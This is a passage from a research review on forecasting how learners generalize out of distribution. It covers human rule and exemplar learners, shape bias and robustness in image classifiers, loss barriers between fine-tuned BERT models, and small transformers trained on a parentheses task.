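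Those 88 unsorted students did about as well as the exemplar learners on transfer questions. If they had been the same mixture of types as the other students, they should have answered about 78% correctly, which is closer to the rule learners' score. Perhaps few of them were rule learners, or perhaps rule learners did better partly because they tend to try hard at everything, which neither the ACT nor Raven's matrices would measure very well. *Learning Introductory Biology* gives a reason to doubt the second explanation by reporting that the unsorted students generally kept up with the others on retention questions.

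People's learner type seems to be stable over time. In earlier work with chemistry students, 41 people did the function task twice, a year and a half apart, and 85% got the same label both times. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because two unrelated labels would match 57% of the time if 69% of people were rule learners, as in the biology sample.

Fadler made another attempt to predict how well people learn from course-like material. In her first experiment, rule learners answered every type of question about a set of reading passages better than exemplar learners did, but her second experiment did not replicate this result.

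### Can training behavior reveal the type?

The researchers label a student a "rule learner" if she answers correctly outside the trained range, then use that label to predict how she will answer unfamiliar questions on a biology exam. This isn't circular, because the exam questions played no part in the labeling. But the label itself comes from a transfer test, so the result shows that people who transfer well in one place tend to do so elsewhere. This is more like predicting how a model will handle one distribution shift from how it handled another than predicting its out-of-distribution behavior from in-distribution data. A stricter forecast would have to identify the student's type before she answers any transfer question.

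Asking people how they learned gives evidence about their strategy that doesn't rely on a score from another transfer test. *A Special Issue Introduction* (2026), an overview of research on learning and education, describes an experiment by Little and McDaniel in which people learned that "blasimark" was an animal and "spaksvot" was a plant. The rule was that names for animals ended in "k" and names for plants in "t". People then classified new words such as "blasimart", which looks like the name of a familiar animal but ends like a plant's. Those who said they had been memorizing tended to call it an animal.

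Self-reports have their own problems, however. Herzog and Goldwater noticed that some participants had looked for a rule, failed to find one and fallen back on memorizing, so they added a question that separated trying from succeeding. Of 44 people who answered it about the shape task, 39 said they had tried to find a rule, and 22 said they had found one. For the nonsense words, the numbers were 31 and 12. So looking for a rule did not reliably mean finding one. The researchers also asked these questions after all the strategy tasks, so the answers may partly reflect how the tests had gone.

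General questionnaires do worse. McDaniel, Wally and colleagues (2025), in *Individual Differences in Student Learning*, compared learner type with two standard surveys of whether students try to understand material deeply or just to reproduce it. They found no link between being a rule learner and reporting deeper study habits, though one would expect one. Students may misjudge their own learning, or the surveys may measure something else.

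There are hints that rule and exemplar learners could be told apart during training. Fadler found that the two groups behaved differently while they were still learning the function. In the earlier work she describes, higher Raven's scores went with faster learning among rule learners but not among exemplar learners. In both cases, though, the researchers had already sorted people by how they extrapolated, so the results don't show how accurately one could sort new people from their training trials alone.

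### Is it just working memory?

Working memory is the ability to hold several things in mind and relate them to each other. A learner probably has to compare several trials at once to find the rule behind a set of bars, but can memorize trials one at a time. If people with more working memory are both more likely to find the rule and better at unfamiliar exam questions, learner type could predict exam results without affecting them.

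McDaniel and colleagues found that rule learners had greater working memory capacity on average, but the relation was weak. According to *Learning Introductory Biology*, working memory and reasoning ability together accounted for 10.4% of the variation in learner type in that study. Other results are mixed. Herzog and Goldwater cite one experiment with the allergy task in which people with more working memory were more likely to use the rule, and at least three studies of category learning that found no connection between working memory and strategy. In one of those three, working memory predicted people's overall accuracy but not whether they used a rule.

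Herzog and Goldwater's study included three tests of working memory alongside the five strategy tasks. The scores separated into two components, one for strategy and one for working memory, with a correlation of 0.03. This makes it unlikely that exemplar learners are simply people who lack the capacity to find rules. Herzog and Goldwater are more confident that strategy and working memory are distinct than that they are unrelated, which seems right for a sample of 96. The biology study did not measure working memory directly, so it can't rule out working memory as an explanation for its exam results, although it did control for Raven's scores, which partly overlap with working memory.

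### Changing how people learn

A correlation between how people learn a task and how well that learning transfers could always be due to some unmeasured difference between the people. A stronger test is to give similar people different kinds of training and see whether transfer differs.

Kattner, Cox and Green (2016), in *Transfer in Rule-Based Category Learning Depends on the Training Task*, taught 71 students to sort drawings of feathers into four categories, here called A, B, C and D. For most of the students, the categories differed in the angle of the feather's branches, which averaged 15°, 35°, 55° and 75°. Three groups learned by discrimination, which meant choosing between category names, such as A or C, for each feather. These groups differed in how the researchers arranged the choices. A fourth group learned by identification, which meant seeing each feather with a single name and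 saying whether the name was right.

All the students saw feathers from all four categories during training, but none had to choose between B and C until the transfer test. The groups finished training with nearly equal accuracy, between 93% and 96%. On the transfer test, accuracy dropped significantly in the three discrimination groups but not in the identification group. In the identification group, 2 of 18 students did clearly worse than at the end of training, compared with 16 of 28, 5 of 11 and 9 of 14 in the discrimination groups.

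The groups transferred differently because their tasks required different knowledge. Someone choosing between A and D can use any cut-off between about 25° and 65° and make almost no mistakes, but only a cut-off near 45° also separates B from C. To say whether a feather is a B, a person has to know where the Bs begin and end. Someone who knows this for both B and C can tell them apart without further training. The groups were small, and the evidence for a drop was weak in the group of 11. Still, the experiment shows that people can be equally accurate on the same kind of feathers and have learned different things. It also shows that an observer can sometimes predict transfer from the training task without examining the learner, which makes the training setup a strong baseline predictor, in the terms used for models.

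Comparing examples can also help people find what they have in common. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, studied problems that look different but share a solution. In the best-known problem, a doctor must destroy a tumor with rays that would also damage healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. A story about a general who splits his army to attack a fortress along several roads has the same structure. Fadler reports that people who had worked with two such analogous cases were significantly more likely to solve the new problem than people who had seen only one. Gick and Holyoak proposed that seeing two cases that differ on the surface leads people to form a schema, a general description of the shared solution. Even so, only 52% of the people who had seen two cases transferred the solution.

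An experiment by Goldwater and colleagues, summarized by Herzog and Goldwater, suggests that the effect of training can depend on the learner. People learned categories that they could tell apart by either a color pattern or a spatial relation among the parts. Half of them usually saw examples from the same category in a row, which made comparison easy, while the other half saw the categories alternate more often. Rule learners, identified by a separate task, learned the relation when examples were grouped by category and the colors when the categories alternated more. Exemplar learners learned the colors either way. Neither learner type nor training order alone would have correctly predicted what everyone learned.

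A forecast also has to take the test into account. Morris, Bransford and Franks (1977), in *Levels of Processing versus Transfer Appropriate Processing*, had people judge words either by their meaning or by whether they rhymed with another word. On an ordinary recognition test, people remembered words better if they had judged their meaning. But when they had to pick out new words that rhymed with ones they had studied, they did better after judging rhymes. Transfer-appropriate processing is the idea that how well a way of learning transfers depends on how well it matches what the later task requires, so no strategy is best for every test. For instance, Fadler's exemplar learners did better than her rule learners at recognizing items they had seen before in a concept-learning task.

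Experts in a subject seem to represent problems in a way that suits many later tasks. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked people to sort physics problems. Novices grouped them by the objects they mentioned, such as inclined planes, while experts grouped them by the principle that could solve them, such as conservation of energy. This fits the idea that people transfer what they know between problems they see as similar. But experts also have years of practice and much more knowledge, so the sorting alone doesn't show that seeing principles makes them good at new problems.

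### How far does transfer go?

Many psychologists doubt that people transfer much at all, whatever their strategy. Kattner and colleagues describe a "curse of specificity" that researchers have found in almost every area of learning. For example, people improve with practice at detecting a tiny sideways offset between two vertical lines, but if the experimenter turns the display by 90 degrees, their performance returns to where it started.

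Far transfer, to tasks with quite different content or in a different setting, is rarer still. The meta-analysis *Is Working Memory Training Effective?* (Melby-Lervåg and Hulme, 2013) found that people improved on tasks like the ones they had practiced, but found no convincing evidence that the training helped with reading words or arithmetic. This fits one of the oldest theories of transfer, which holds that transfer depends on how many elements two tasks share (*Transfer in Learning New Vocabulary*, 2025). Models of exemplar learning rest on a similar idea.

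This scepticism doesn't contradict the narrower results on learner type. The biology students had to apply what they learned in a course to new questions in the same course. The function-learning task with bars was meant to measure how they learned, not to improve their biology, and their tendency to learn in a certain way carried over to the course. But the scepticism does limit what one can forecast, because a person may have learned a good rule and still not recognize that it applies.

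### The same test for neural networks

In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) adapted the distinction between rules and exemplars for neural networks. Other researchers have since used their test on language models. In an example with colored shapes, green objects are called "dax" and purple objects are called "fep", regardless of shape. The test object is always a green circle, and the researchers vary what the learner sees beforehand.

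| Condition | Training examples | What a green circle shares with them |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Color with the dax, shape with the fep |
| Zero shot | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | Color with the dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | Color with the dax, shape with one fep |

Cue conflict reveals which feature a learner prefers, since color and shape predict the name equally well. In the zero-shot condition, rule learners and exemplar learners should both answer "dax". Partial exposure separates them. A rule learner has seen feps of both shapes, concludes that shape doesn't matter and answers "dax". For an exemplar learner, the green circle is as similar to the purple circle as it is to the green diamond, so the answer is a toss-up. The measure of exemplar learning is therefore

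$$\text{EvR} = \text{acc}_{\text{zero shot}} - \text{acc}_{\text{partial exposure}},$$

where both accuracies are for the combination of features that was missing from training. A pure rule learner scores 0.

Dasgupta and colleagues first checked the measure on simple models whose behavior they knew. A linear classifier, which can't use combinations of features, scored 0. A model that labels new points by their similarity to the training points scored high. Small neural networks scored in between, and larger ones scored higher.

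They then trained a small language network to tell positive from negative film reviews, with the word "film" replacing the irrelevant shape. When no training review contained the word, the network was right about 84% of the held-out reviews that did. When the word appeared in training, but only in reviews with the opposite sentiment to the held-out ones, accuracy fell to 30%. More varied training data made the network worse, even though the rule it needed was the same. The 30% doesn't reflect exemplar learning alone, because an undecided learner would be right half the time. The cue-conflict condition showed that the network learned "film" more easily than the tone of a review, and this preference must account for some of the drop.

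In the next experiment, Dasgupta and colleagues trained image classifiers on photographs of celebrities, using six pairs of features such as sex and hair color. Accuracy was lower under partial exposure, even after they accounted for which feature the networks found easier. For example, a classifier trained to recognize men correctly classified about 60% of blond men when its training data included blond women, and about 75% when the researchers removed all the blond women.

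In partial exposure, hair color partly predicts sex, with a correlation of 0.58. When the researchers built training sets with the same correlation but a different mixture of combinations, the drop in accuracy nearly disappeared. The correlation alone therefore doesn't explain the drop, and the strength of a misleading correlation in the training data is not enough to predict what a network will do with a missing combination.

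The comparison with people is loose in several ways. Dasgupta and colleagues expected people to follow the rule under partial exposure, based on earlier psychology, but they ran the experiments only on networks. Most of Herzog and Goldwater's participants did not follow the rule with nonsense words, so the difference is not simply that people use rules and networks use exemplars. "Exemplar" also describes a person who memorized pairs in the bar task, but a network classifier that uses more features than it needs, whether or not it memorized anything.

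A person's learner type is useful because it carries over, to some extent, from one task to the next. The networks' scores, by contrast, varied widely from one pair of features to another, while the size of the image classifiers made no difference. EvR also compares networks trained separately on different data, so it describes a training recipe rather than an individual network. Calculating it requires first testing the networks on the missing combination, and their behavior there is what a forecaster would want to predict.

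## Does reliance on texture or shape predict an image model's robustness?

Dasgupta and colleagues' test with conflicting colors and shapes has a better-known counterpart in photographs. Experiments in which texture and shape conflicted suggested that image classifiers relied on texture, such as an animal's fur or skin. Many researchers had assumed that classifiers recognize objects by shape, as people mostly do. The finding led to the best-known attempt to predict robustness from a named strategy. A classifier that relies on shape should cope better with noise, snow and other disturbances, according to this prediction, because these easily alter textures but leave shapes fairly intact.

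### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard type of image classifier. They collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or a crowd of bottles, from 16 categories. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 combinations, such as a cat's outline with elephant skin. All four networks recognized every original object and texture, so a network that labeled this combination "elephant" could still recognize the original cat.

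Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}.$$

If a network names the shape's category for 150 of 1,000 pictures, the texture's category for 450 and some other category for 400, its shape bias is 150/(150 + 450), or 25%, because the last 400 are excluded. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%.

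Shape bias is measured on images such as a cat with elephant skin, which are out of distribution for a network trained on ordinary photographs. Predicting robustness from shape bias therefore means using behavior under one distribution shift to predict behavior under another. The same is true of predictions based on learner type in people.

### Training on stylized images

To change the networks' strategy, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. To check that this had worked, they trained networks that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Such a network had the right category among its top five answers 70% of the time with ordinary pictures and 10% of the time with stylized ones.

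A ResNet-50 trained on the stylized pictures had a shape bias of 81%. Its training included none of the distortions the researchers tested, such as noise and reduced contrast, but it did better than the standard network on all of them except blur.

The results on ImageNet-C, a benchmark with 15 kinds of corruption, were less favorable. Its score compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, an older network that scores 100 by definition, so lower is better. The standard ResNet-50 scored 76.7. The one trained only on stylized pictures scored 77.3, so its shape bias of 81% brought no overall gain. It did better than the standard network on Gaussian noise (71.2 against 79.8) but worse on out-of-focus pictures (88.8 against 74.7). Training on ordinary and stylized pictures together lowered the overall score to 69.3.

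### Did shape bias cause the gain?

Stylized training raises shape bias, but it also exposes a network to a much wider variety of pictures. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated these two effects by training on edge maps, which are outline drawings that a computer makes from photographs. They trained versions of a smaller network, ResNet-18, on 20 ImageNet categories. Each version learned from a different kind of picture, with ordinary photographs mixed in later. All the versions classified about 87% of ordinary photographs correctly, so ID accuracy could not explain differences in robustness.

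| Training pictures | Shape answers, of 100 | Texture answers, of 100 | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Photographs blended with stylized edge maps | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |

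Edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted pictures. The rank correlation between shape answers and accuracy on corrupted pictures is −0.14 across the six networks.

This depends somewhat on how one measures shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues counted shape answers. If one uses the original ratio instead, the network trained on stylized photographs has a shape bias of 34/36, or 94%, and the one trained on edge maps has 46/61, or 75%. The rank correlation then becomes 0.26, which is still weak. On either measure, the most robust network had the second-lowest shape bias. With three other architectures, training on edge maps and then stylized photographs again produced more shape answers but less robustness than training on stylized photographs alone.

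Mummadi and colleagues concluded that stylizing images works as data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the data. The varied images make a network more robust. They also make texture a poor predictor of the category, which increases the network's shape bias. Shape bias and robustness therefore rise together because the varied images cause both.

Another experiment suggests that the standard network already had features that could work on corrupted pictures. The researchers used blurred pictures to adjust only the settings that rescale and shift the network's internal signals, leaving most of its weights unchanged. Its accuracy on blurred pictures rose from 43% to 77%. The cue-conflict test shows which features decide a network's answers, but a network may have other useful features that have little effect on those answers.

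### Forty-eight versions of one network

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed in training but not in architecture. They tested them on ordinary pictures, corrupted or unusually hard pictures, pictures in other media such as sketches, and adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes computed to make a network fail. Five of the 48 show how little shape bias alone reveals:

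| Training | Shape bias | Ordinary pictures | Corrupted | Sketches | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer standard recipe | 0.17 | 80.3% | 50.0% | 28.4% | 39.9% |
| Original recipe | 0.21 | 76.2% | 41.1% | 24.1% | 18.4% |
| Two augmentation methods combined | 0.52 | 75.8% | 59.5% | 32.6% | 40.4% |
| Strong adversarial training | 0.72 | 54.5% | 28.8% | 18.6% | 52.6% |
| Stylized pictures only | 0.81 | 60.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% | 12.3% |

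Shape bias can be a good predictor of robustness among networks trained with the same recipe. Adversarial training means training a network on pictures altered by attacks. In one series of ten networks trained this way with increasingly strong attacks, accuracy under attack rose from 19% to 64% as shape bias rose from 0.21 to 0.48, then fell to 54% at a shape bias of 0.69. The stylized-only network had a shape bias of 0.81 but only 12% accuracy under attack, far below what the trend among the networks trained on weaker attacks would suggest.

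Among the networks without adversarial training, shape bias correlated only with performance on sketches and other media, and only moderately. Across all 48 networks, those with a higher shape bias tended to have lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, which complicates the comparison because they had less accuracy to lose. The stylized-only network kept 66% of its accuracy on corrupted pictures, against 54% for the network trained with the original recipe, so it was more robust by this measure. But the network with strong adversarial training kept only 53%, despite its shape bias of 0.72.

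Gavrikov and Keuper also measured how well networks could use only coarse or only fine detail, and which scales of detail they were most sensitive to. None of these measures predicted performance on every kind of test. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, the baseline predictor, had an average correlation of 0.79 with the other tests, excluding stylized pictures and attacks, so it was hard to improve on for most of these shifts. The study covers mainly one architecture, and its adversarially trained networks were very similar to each other, so it can't rule out that shape bias matters in other settings.

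### Is the measurement sound?

Texture bias may be partly a product of the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer also copies color and pieces of shape, and spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. Participants in the original experiment chose their answers by clicking icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them toward shape.

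Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy after the researchers smoothed away texture, and 83% after they cut the pictures into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which disrupts overall shape. It kept only 28% with a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes such as the outlines of parts. With the same 6-by-6 grid, people kept 76%, a ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62%, and CLIP, a model that learned from pictures paired with text, kept 76%. These results suggest that the network with basic training relied mainly on local shape.

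This method is also flawed, because smoothing leaves some texture behind and shuffling creates false edges. Smoothing is also similar to blur, so using it to predict how well a network will perform on blurred images would come close to measuring the same thing twice.

Another weakness of the cue-conflict test is that it measures shape bias as a ratio. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. The score can therefore rise because a network has become worse at recognizing textures. For example, when they stored networks' weights with less and less numerical precision, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell but shape bias on the cue-conflict test rose.

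Kim and colleagues built a test with separate, clearly recognizable shape and texture pictures. A standard ResNet-50 relied about equally on both cues in this test, and adversarial training did not significantly change the balance. The high shape bias of adversarially trained networks on the original test may therefore be weak evidence of how well they recognize shapes.

"Shape" also covers several different abilities. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged, for example, as a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A model gets credit only if it recognizes both, so it has to use the arrangement of the pieces. Two models with about 75% accuracy on ImageNet scored 24% and 78% on this test. Stylized and adversarial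 training raised shape bias considerably but had little effect on scores on this test.

Across 86 models, the new anagram score had a correlation of 0.81 with robustness to noise, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. The more precise measure of strategy therefore predicted robustness better, though shape bias was still useful in this varied group. The models differed in architecture and training data, which could have affected both their anagram scores and their robustness.

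### Models that follow instructions

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, and the wording of the question can change whether they rely on shape or texture. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that prompts could shift these models' shape bias, but that completely reversing it was hard. People also kept much of their shape bias when told to ignore shape, with it falling from 96% to only about 70%.

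*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on seven other conflicts between cues, such as a picture of one object with the name of another written across it. With a neutral question, Qwen3.5-9B chose the pictured object in 88% of its answers that matched either cue. When prompted to attend to the text, it chose the text 98.5% of the time. Prompts had much less effect when one object appeared in the coarse detail and another in the fine detail. Asking for the object in the fine detail raised the rate of choosing it only from 44% to 58%. A label for these models' strategy therefore has to specify the prompt, and sometimes the model's size, because the preference for the object over the text ranged from 29% to 97% within the Qwen3.5 family.

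### Why the forecast failed

The original idea is still common. *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) states that models with a high shape bias are more robust to out-of-distribution data, and *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) suggests that shifting from texture to shape may help models generalize.

The anagram results offer some support for the idea that a better test of shape reliance would predict robustness. But Mummadi and colleagues also measured shape reliance by shuffling pieces of ordinary photographs, without any style transfer. The network trained on edge maps again appeared to rely more on shape than the one trained on stylized photographs, because its accuracy on shuffled pictures was lower (28% against 36%), yet it was still much less robust to corruption.

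A better explanation is that training on varied pictures produces both shape bias and robustness. As long as networks get their shape bias this way, it can indicate robustness even if it contributes nothing to it. The forecast fails for a network that gets its shape bias from edge maps. For that network, knowing how it was trained would be more useful than knowing its shape bias.

Even an accurate label, such as "relies on shape", can be too coarse to predict how a network will handle a particular shift. Reliance on shape plausibly helps with sketches, which lack the textures of photographs, and the stylized-only network recognized more sketches than the standard one despite being 16 points less accurate on ordinary pictures. But blur softens the edges that define a shape, and Geirhos and colleagues suggested that their stylized network did badly on blurred pictures partly because it relied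 on sharp edges. Unlike NESTED, which determines a model's answer to every string of parentheses, reliance on shape doesn't fully determine a network's answer to a blurred picture of a cat. The answer also depends on how the network detects the shape and how much of the information it uses is removed by the blur.

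## Can measurements on familiar data reveal which rule a model will apply?

Tests of shape bias and of human learner type both require out-of-distribution (OOD) examples. To forecast from in-distribution (ID) data alone, researchers have to look inside the model. They have tried comparing the weights of many models and examining each model's attention patterns.

### Mixing the weights of two models

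A network's weights are a long list of numbers. Two models with the same architecture have lists of the same length, so a researcher can mix them in any proportion. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the two lists, a mixture is

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B.$$

When $\alpha$ is 1 the mixture is model A, and when it is 0 the mixture is model B. The values in between trace a straight line from one model to the other, which is why the procedure is called linear interpolation. Every point on the line is a network, and the researcher can measure its loss $L$, the quantity that training tries to reduce, on ID examples. On some lines the loss stays low all the way. On others it rises in the middle, so that the mixtures do worse than either model. Such a rise is a loss barrier, and its height is

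$$\text{BH}(\theta_A, \theta_B) = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1}\left[L(\theta_\alpha) - \big(\alpha L(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\big)\right].$$

If model A has a loss of 0.4, model B a loss of 0.5 and the halfway mixture a loss of 0.9, the barrier at that point is 0.9 minus the two models' average loss of 0.45, which is 0.45.

Earlier studies of image classifiers had mostly found no loss barriers between models fine-tuned from the same starting weights, but Juneja and colleagues found barriers between some text classifiers. They took the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on MNLI and picked the five best and five worst on the HANS pairs where the lexical-overlap shortcut fails. On ordinary MNLI examples, the loss stayed low along lines joining two good models or two bad ones, but lines joining a good model to a bad one tended to cross a barrier.

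Juneja and colleagues sorted all 100 models using a stricter measure, the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between two models. Suppose the loss along a line runs 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5. The barrier height from end to end is zero, because no mixture has a higher loss than the two models. But the loss rises from 0.3 to 0.5 between the two low points, so the convexity gap is 0.2. They estimated this gap for every pair of models from 512 ID examples, then grouped the models with spectral clustering, a standard method for finding groups from pairwise distances.

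They did the same for two other tasks. The QQP task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and its OOD test, PAWS, uses scrambled word order. The CoLA task is to decide whether a sentence is acceptable English, and its OOD test uses sentences from linguistics papers that were not a source of training data.

| Task | Models | Measure | ID score, larger and smaller cluster | OOD score, larger and smaller cluster |
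|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 100 | Accuracy | 84.4%, 83.9% | 30.1%, 9.6% |
| QQP | 100 | F1 | 0.879, 0.872 | 0.436, 0.424 |
| CoLA | 48 | Correlation with true labels | 0.601, 0.600 | 0.537, 0.576 |

(F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.)

### How well do the clusters match strategies?

The result is clearest for MNLI. The best of the 12 models in the smaller cluster got only about 16% of the lexical-overlap pairs right. Yet models in this cluster tended to do better on pairs where the constituent shortcut fails, meaning the shortcut of accepting any complete phrase or clause of the premise as entailed. Juneja and colleagues explain that a model has to recognize phrases before it can use this shortcut. Models in the smaller cluster seem to treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words, whereas those in the larger one learn some syntax and some syntactic shortcuts. The barrier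 therefore separates two imperfect strategies, and neither cluster is better on every kind of new data.

For QQP the evidence is weak. The two clusters differ by only 0.012 on the scrambled questions, and ID performance tracks the clusters better than PAWS performance does. Juneja and colleagues accept that word scrambling may not be the right description of how these clusters differ. For CoLA, the smaller cluster was a single model with an ordinary ID score and the best OOD score of all 48 models. If the barriers were unrelated to OOD performance, that model would still have the best OOD score one time in 48 by chance.

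On MNLI, ID accuracy alone would also have identified some of the 12 weak models, because the half-point gap is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger cluster. The clusters overlap more in MNLI accuracy, however, than in accuracy on the lexical-overlap pairs. The straight-line distance between two models' weights predicted OOD behavior about as well as the convexity gap, and calculating it requires no examples. How sharply the loss rises around a single model, a measure that some researchers have linked to good generalization, was a poor predictor.

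The clusters show which models belong together but not what strategy each group uses. To label the strategies, someone has to test at least one member of each cluster on HANS. Each label then serves as a forecast for the untested members of its cluster, which is of little use to someone who has only one model. The forecast is also rough, since accuracy on the lexical-overlap pairs had a standard deviation of 11 points within the larger MNLI cluster.

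The same measurement may work before training ends. Juneja and colleagues tracked the QQP models during fine-tuning. Those near the center of a cluster moved further into it, while some near the boundary drifted to the larger cluster. Convexity gaps computed on the training examples also predicted which MNLI models would fail on lexical overlap, so a forecaster doesn't need a separate validation set.

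This doesn't work for every model. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, and its fine-tuned versions formed no clear clusters, although the barriers between them were about as large as BERT's. The clusters also mostly disappeared when the researchers trained BERT's final classifier before the rest of the network.

### What a barrier implies

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, studied the same question with image classifiers. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' performance intact. For example, a classifier that relies on an object's shape should be unaffected by a new background, and one that relies on the background should not. They conjecture that if a barrier separates two models, and reordering the neurons doesn't remove it, then the models use different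 mechanisms. (Reordering a network's neurons changes its list of weights but not its behavior, so it could otherwise produce barriers that mean nothing.)

To test this, they added a small box to pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection, with its position indicating the correct category. Networks trained on these pictures learned to use the box. The researchers then fine-tuned them on pictures without boxes. At a high learning rate, which changes the weights more at each step, a barrier appeared between the old and new versions, and the new version no longer depended on the box. At lower learning rates there was usually no barrier, and the network kept using the box. In one such case, a fine-tuned network classified 76% of pictures correctly when they had no box, but only 24% when a box appeared in a random position. Someone who tested it only on pictures without boxes would have thought that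 fine-tuning had removed the shortcut.

Lubana and colleagues also designed a training method that pushes a network across a barrier. In the same setting, it raised accuracy on pictures with randomly placed boxes from 24% to 73%. The method also trains the network to represent pictures similarly whether or not they contain boxes, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to crossing the barrier.

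Under the conjecture, a barrier between two models is evidence that they use different mechanisms. But models with different mechanisms can sometimes be connected without a barrier, particularly if the mechanisms are about equally complex. A forecaster who finds no barrier between a new model and a well-tested one therefore can't be sure that the new model will behave the same way.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, located the difference between the BERT models more precisely. They took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 on lexical overlap, joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, and tested these hybrids on ordinary MNLI examples. Joining two models from the same group barely reduced accuracy, wherever the join was. Joining models from different groups reduced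 it significantly, but only when the first model supplied more than about three quarters of the layers. A direct comparison of the models' internal representations separated the groups at the same depth.

This suggests that all the models learn similar features and differ only in the last few layers. It also confirms that in-distribution data can reveal the difference. But Brown and colleagues chose models from the two extremes of HANS scores and did not try to sort them automatically, so their result doesn't show how accurate a forecast would be for an average model.

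### The 270 parentheses models

Comparing weights requires at least two models. Li and colleagues looked for a sign that a forecaster could find in a single model. They used the parentheses task, in which the EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED rules agree on every training string. An early version of the work, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), covered only this task. The current version adds a second task, in English, and forecasts for models held out from the analysis.

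The 270 transformers are tiny, with 53,000 to 153,000 weights each. Equal numbers have one, two and three layers. Li and colleagues also varied the number of attention heads, the random seeds for the starting weights and the order of the data, and the weight decay, a penalty that pushes weights toward zero during training. They trained each model for five passes through 200,000 different strings. Half the strings were properly nested, and half had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. All 270 models reached at least 99% ID accuracy.

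The two rules give different answers on every OOD string, such as `())(`. Li and colleagues define OOD accuracy as the share of these strings that a model labels False, which is the answer NESTED requires. A model that follows EQUAL-COUNT exactly scores 0%.

| Layers | Models | Follow EQUAL-COUNT exactly | Follow FIRST-SYMBOL | At least 90% OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 18 | 0 |
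| 2 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 0 | 13 |

When the researchers grouped the models by their answers to individual OOD strings, they found three clusters rather than two. Models in the third follow a rule called FIRST-SYMBOL, which gives True if the string begins with an opening parenthesis and False otherwise. About 55% of the OOD strings begin with a closing parenthesis, so these models have an OOD accuracy of about 55%. Someone who saw only that accuracy might have concluded that the models were guessing.

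These models can't be using FIRST-SYMBOL on ID data. Every nested string begins with an opening parenthesis, but so do about half of the other strings, so the rule would be right only about 75% of the time. The rule seems to be left over from early training, when most one-layer models answer this way for a while. All 18 models that kept it were among the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay. With weight decay, every one-layer model ended up with EQUAL-COUNT, presumably because the penalty removed whatever the model no longer needed.

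This finding complicates forecasting. A forecaster who listed the rules that fit the training data would include EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED but not FIRST-SYMBOL, which doesn't fit. Even in this simple task, some models apply a rule to OOD data that they don't apply to ID data.

Models labeled NESTED also don't always follow the NESTED rule exactly. Only three of the 270 models gave the answer NESTED requires on every OOD string, and most of the deeper models behaved somewhere between the two rules. A correct forecast of "NESTED" for one of these models means that it will reject most badly nested strings, but we can't tell from the forecast which ones.

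### Attention heads that track nesting

To recognize bad nesting, a model must detect positions where the closing parentheses so far outnumber the opening ones. In the earlier notation, position $j$ is a violation if $o(j) < c(j)$. ID strings can contain violations too. In `())(((`, the running count of opening minus closing parentheses is 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2, so the third position is a violation. The string is still ID because its totals are unequal and both rules give False.

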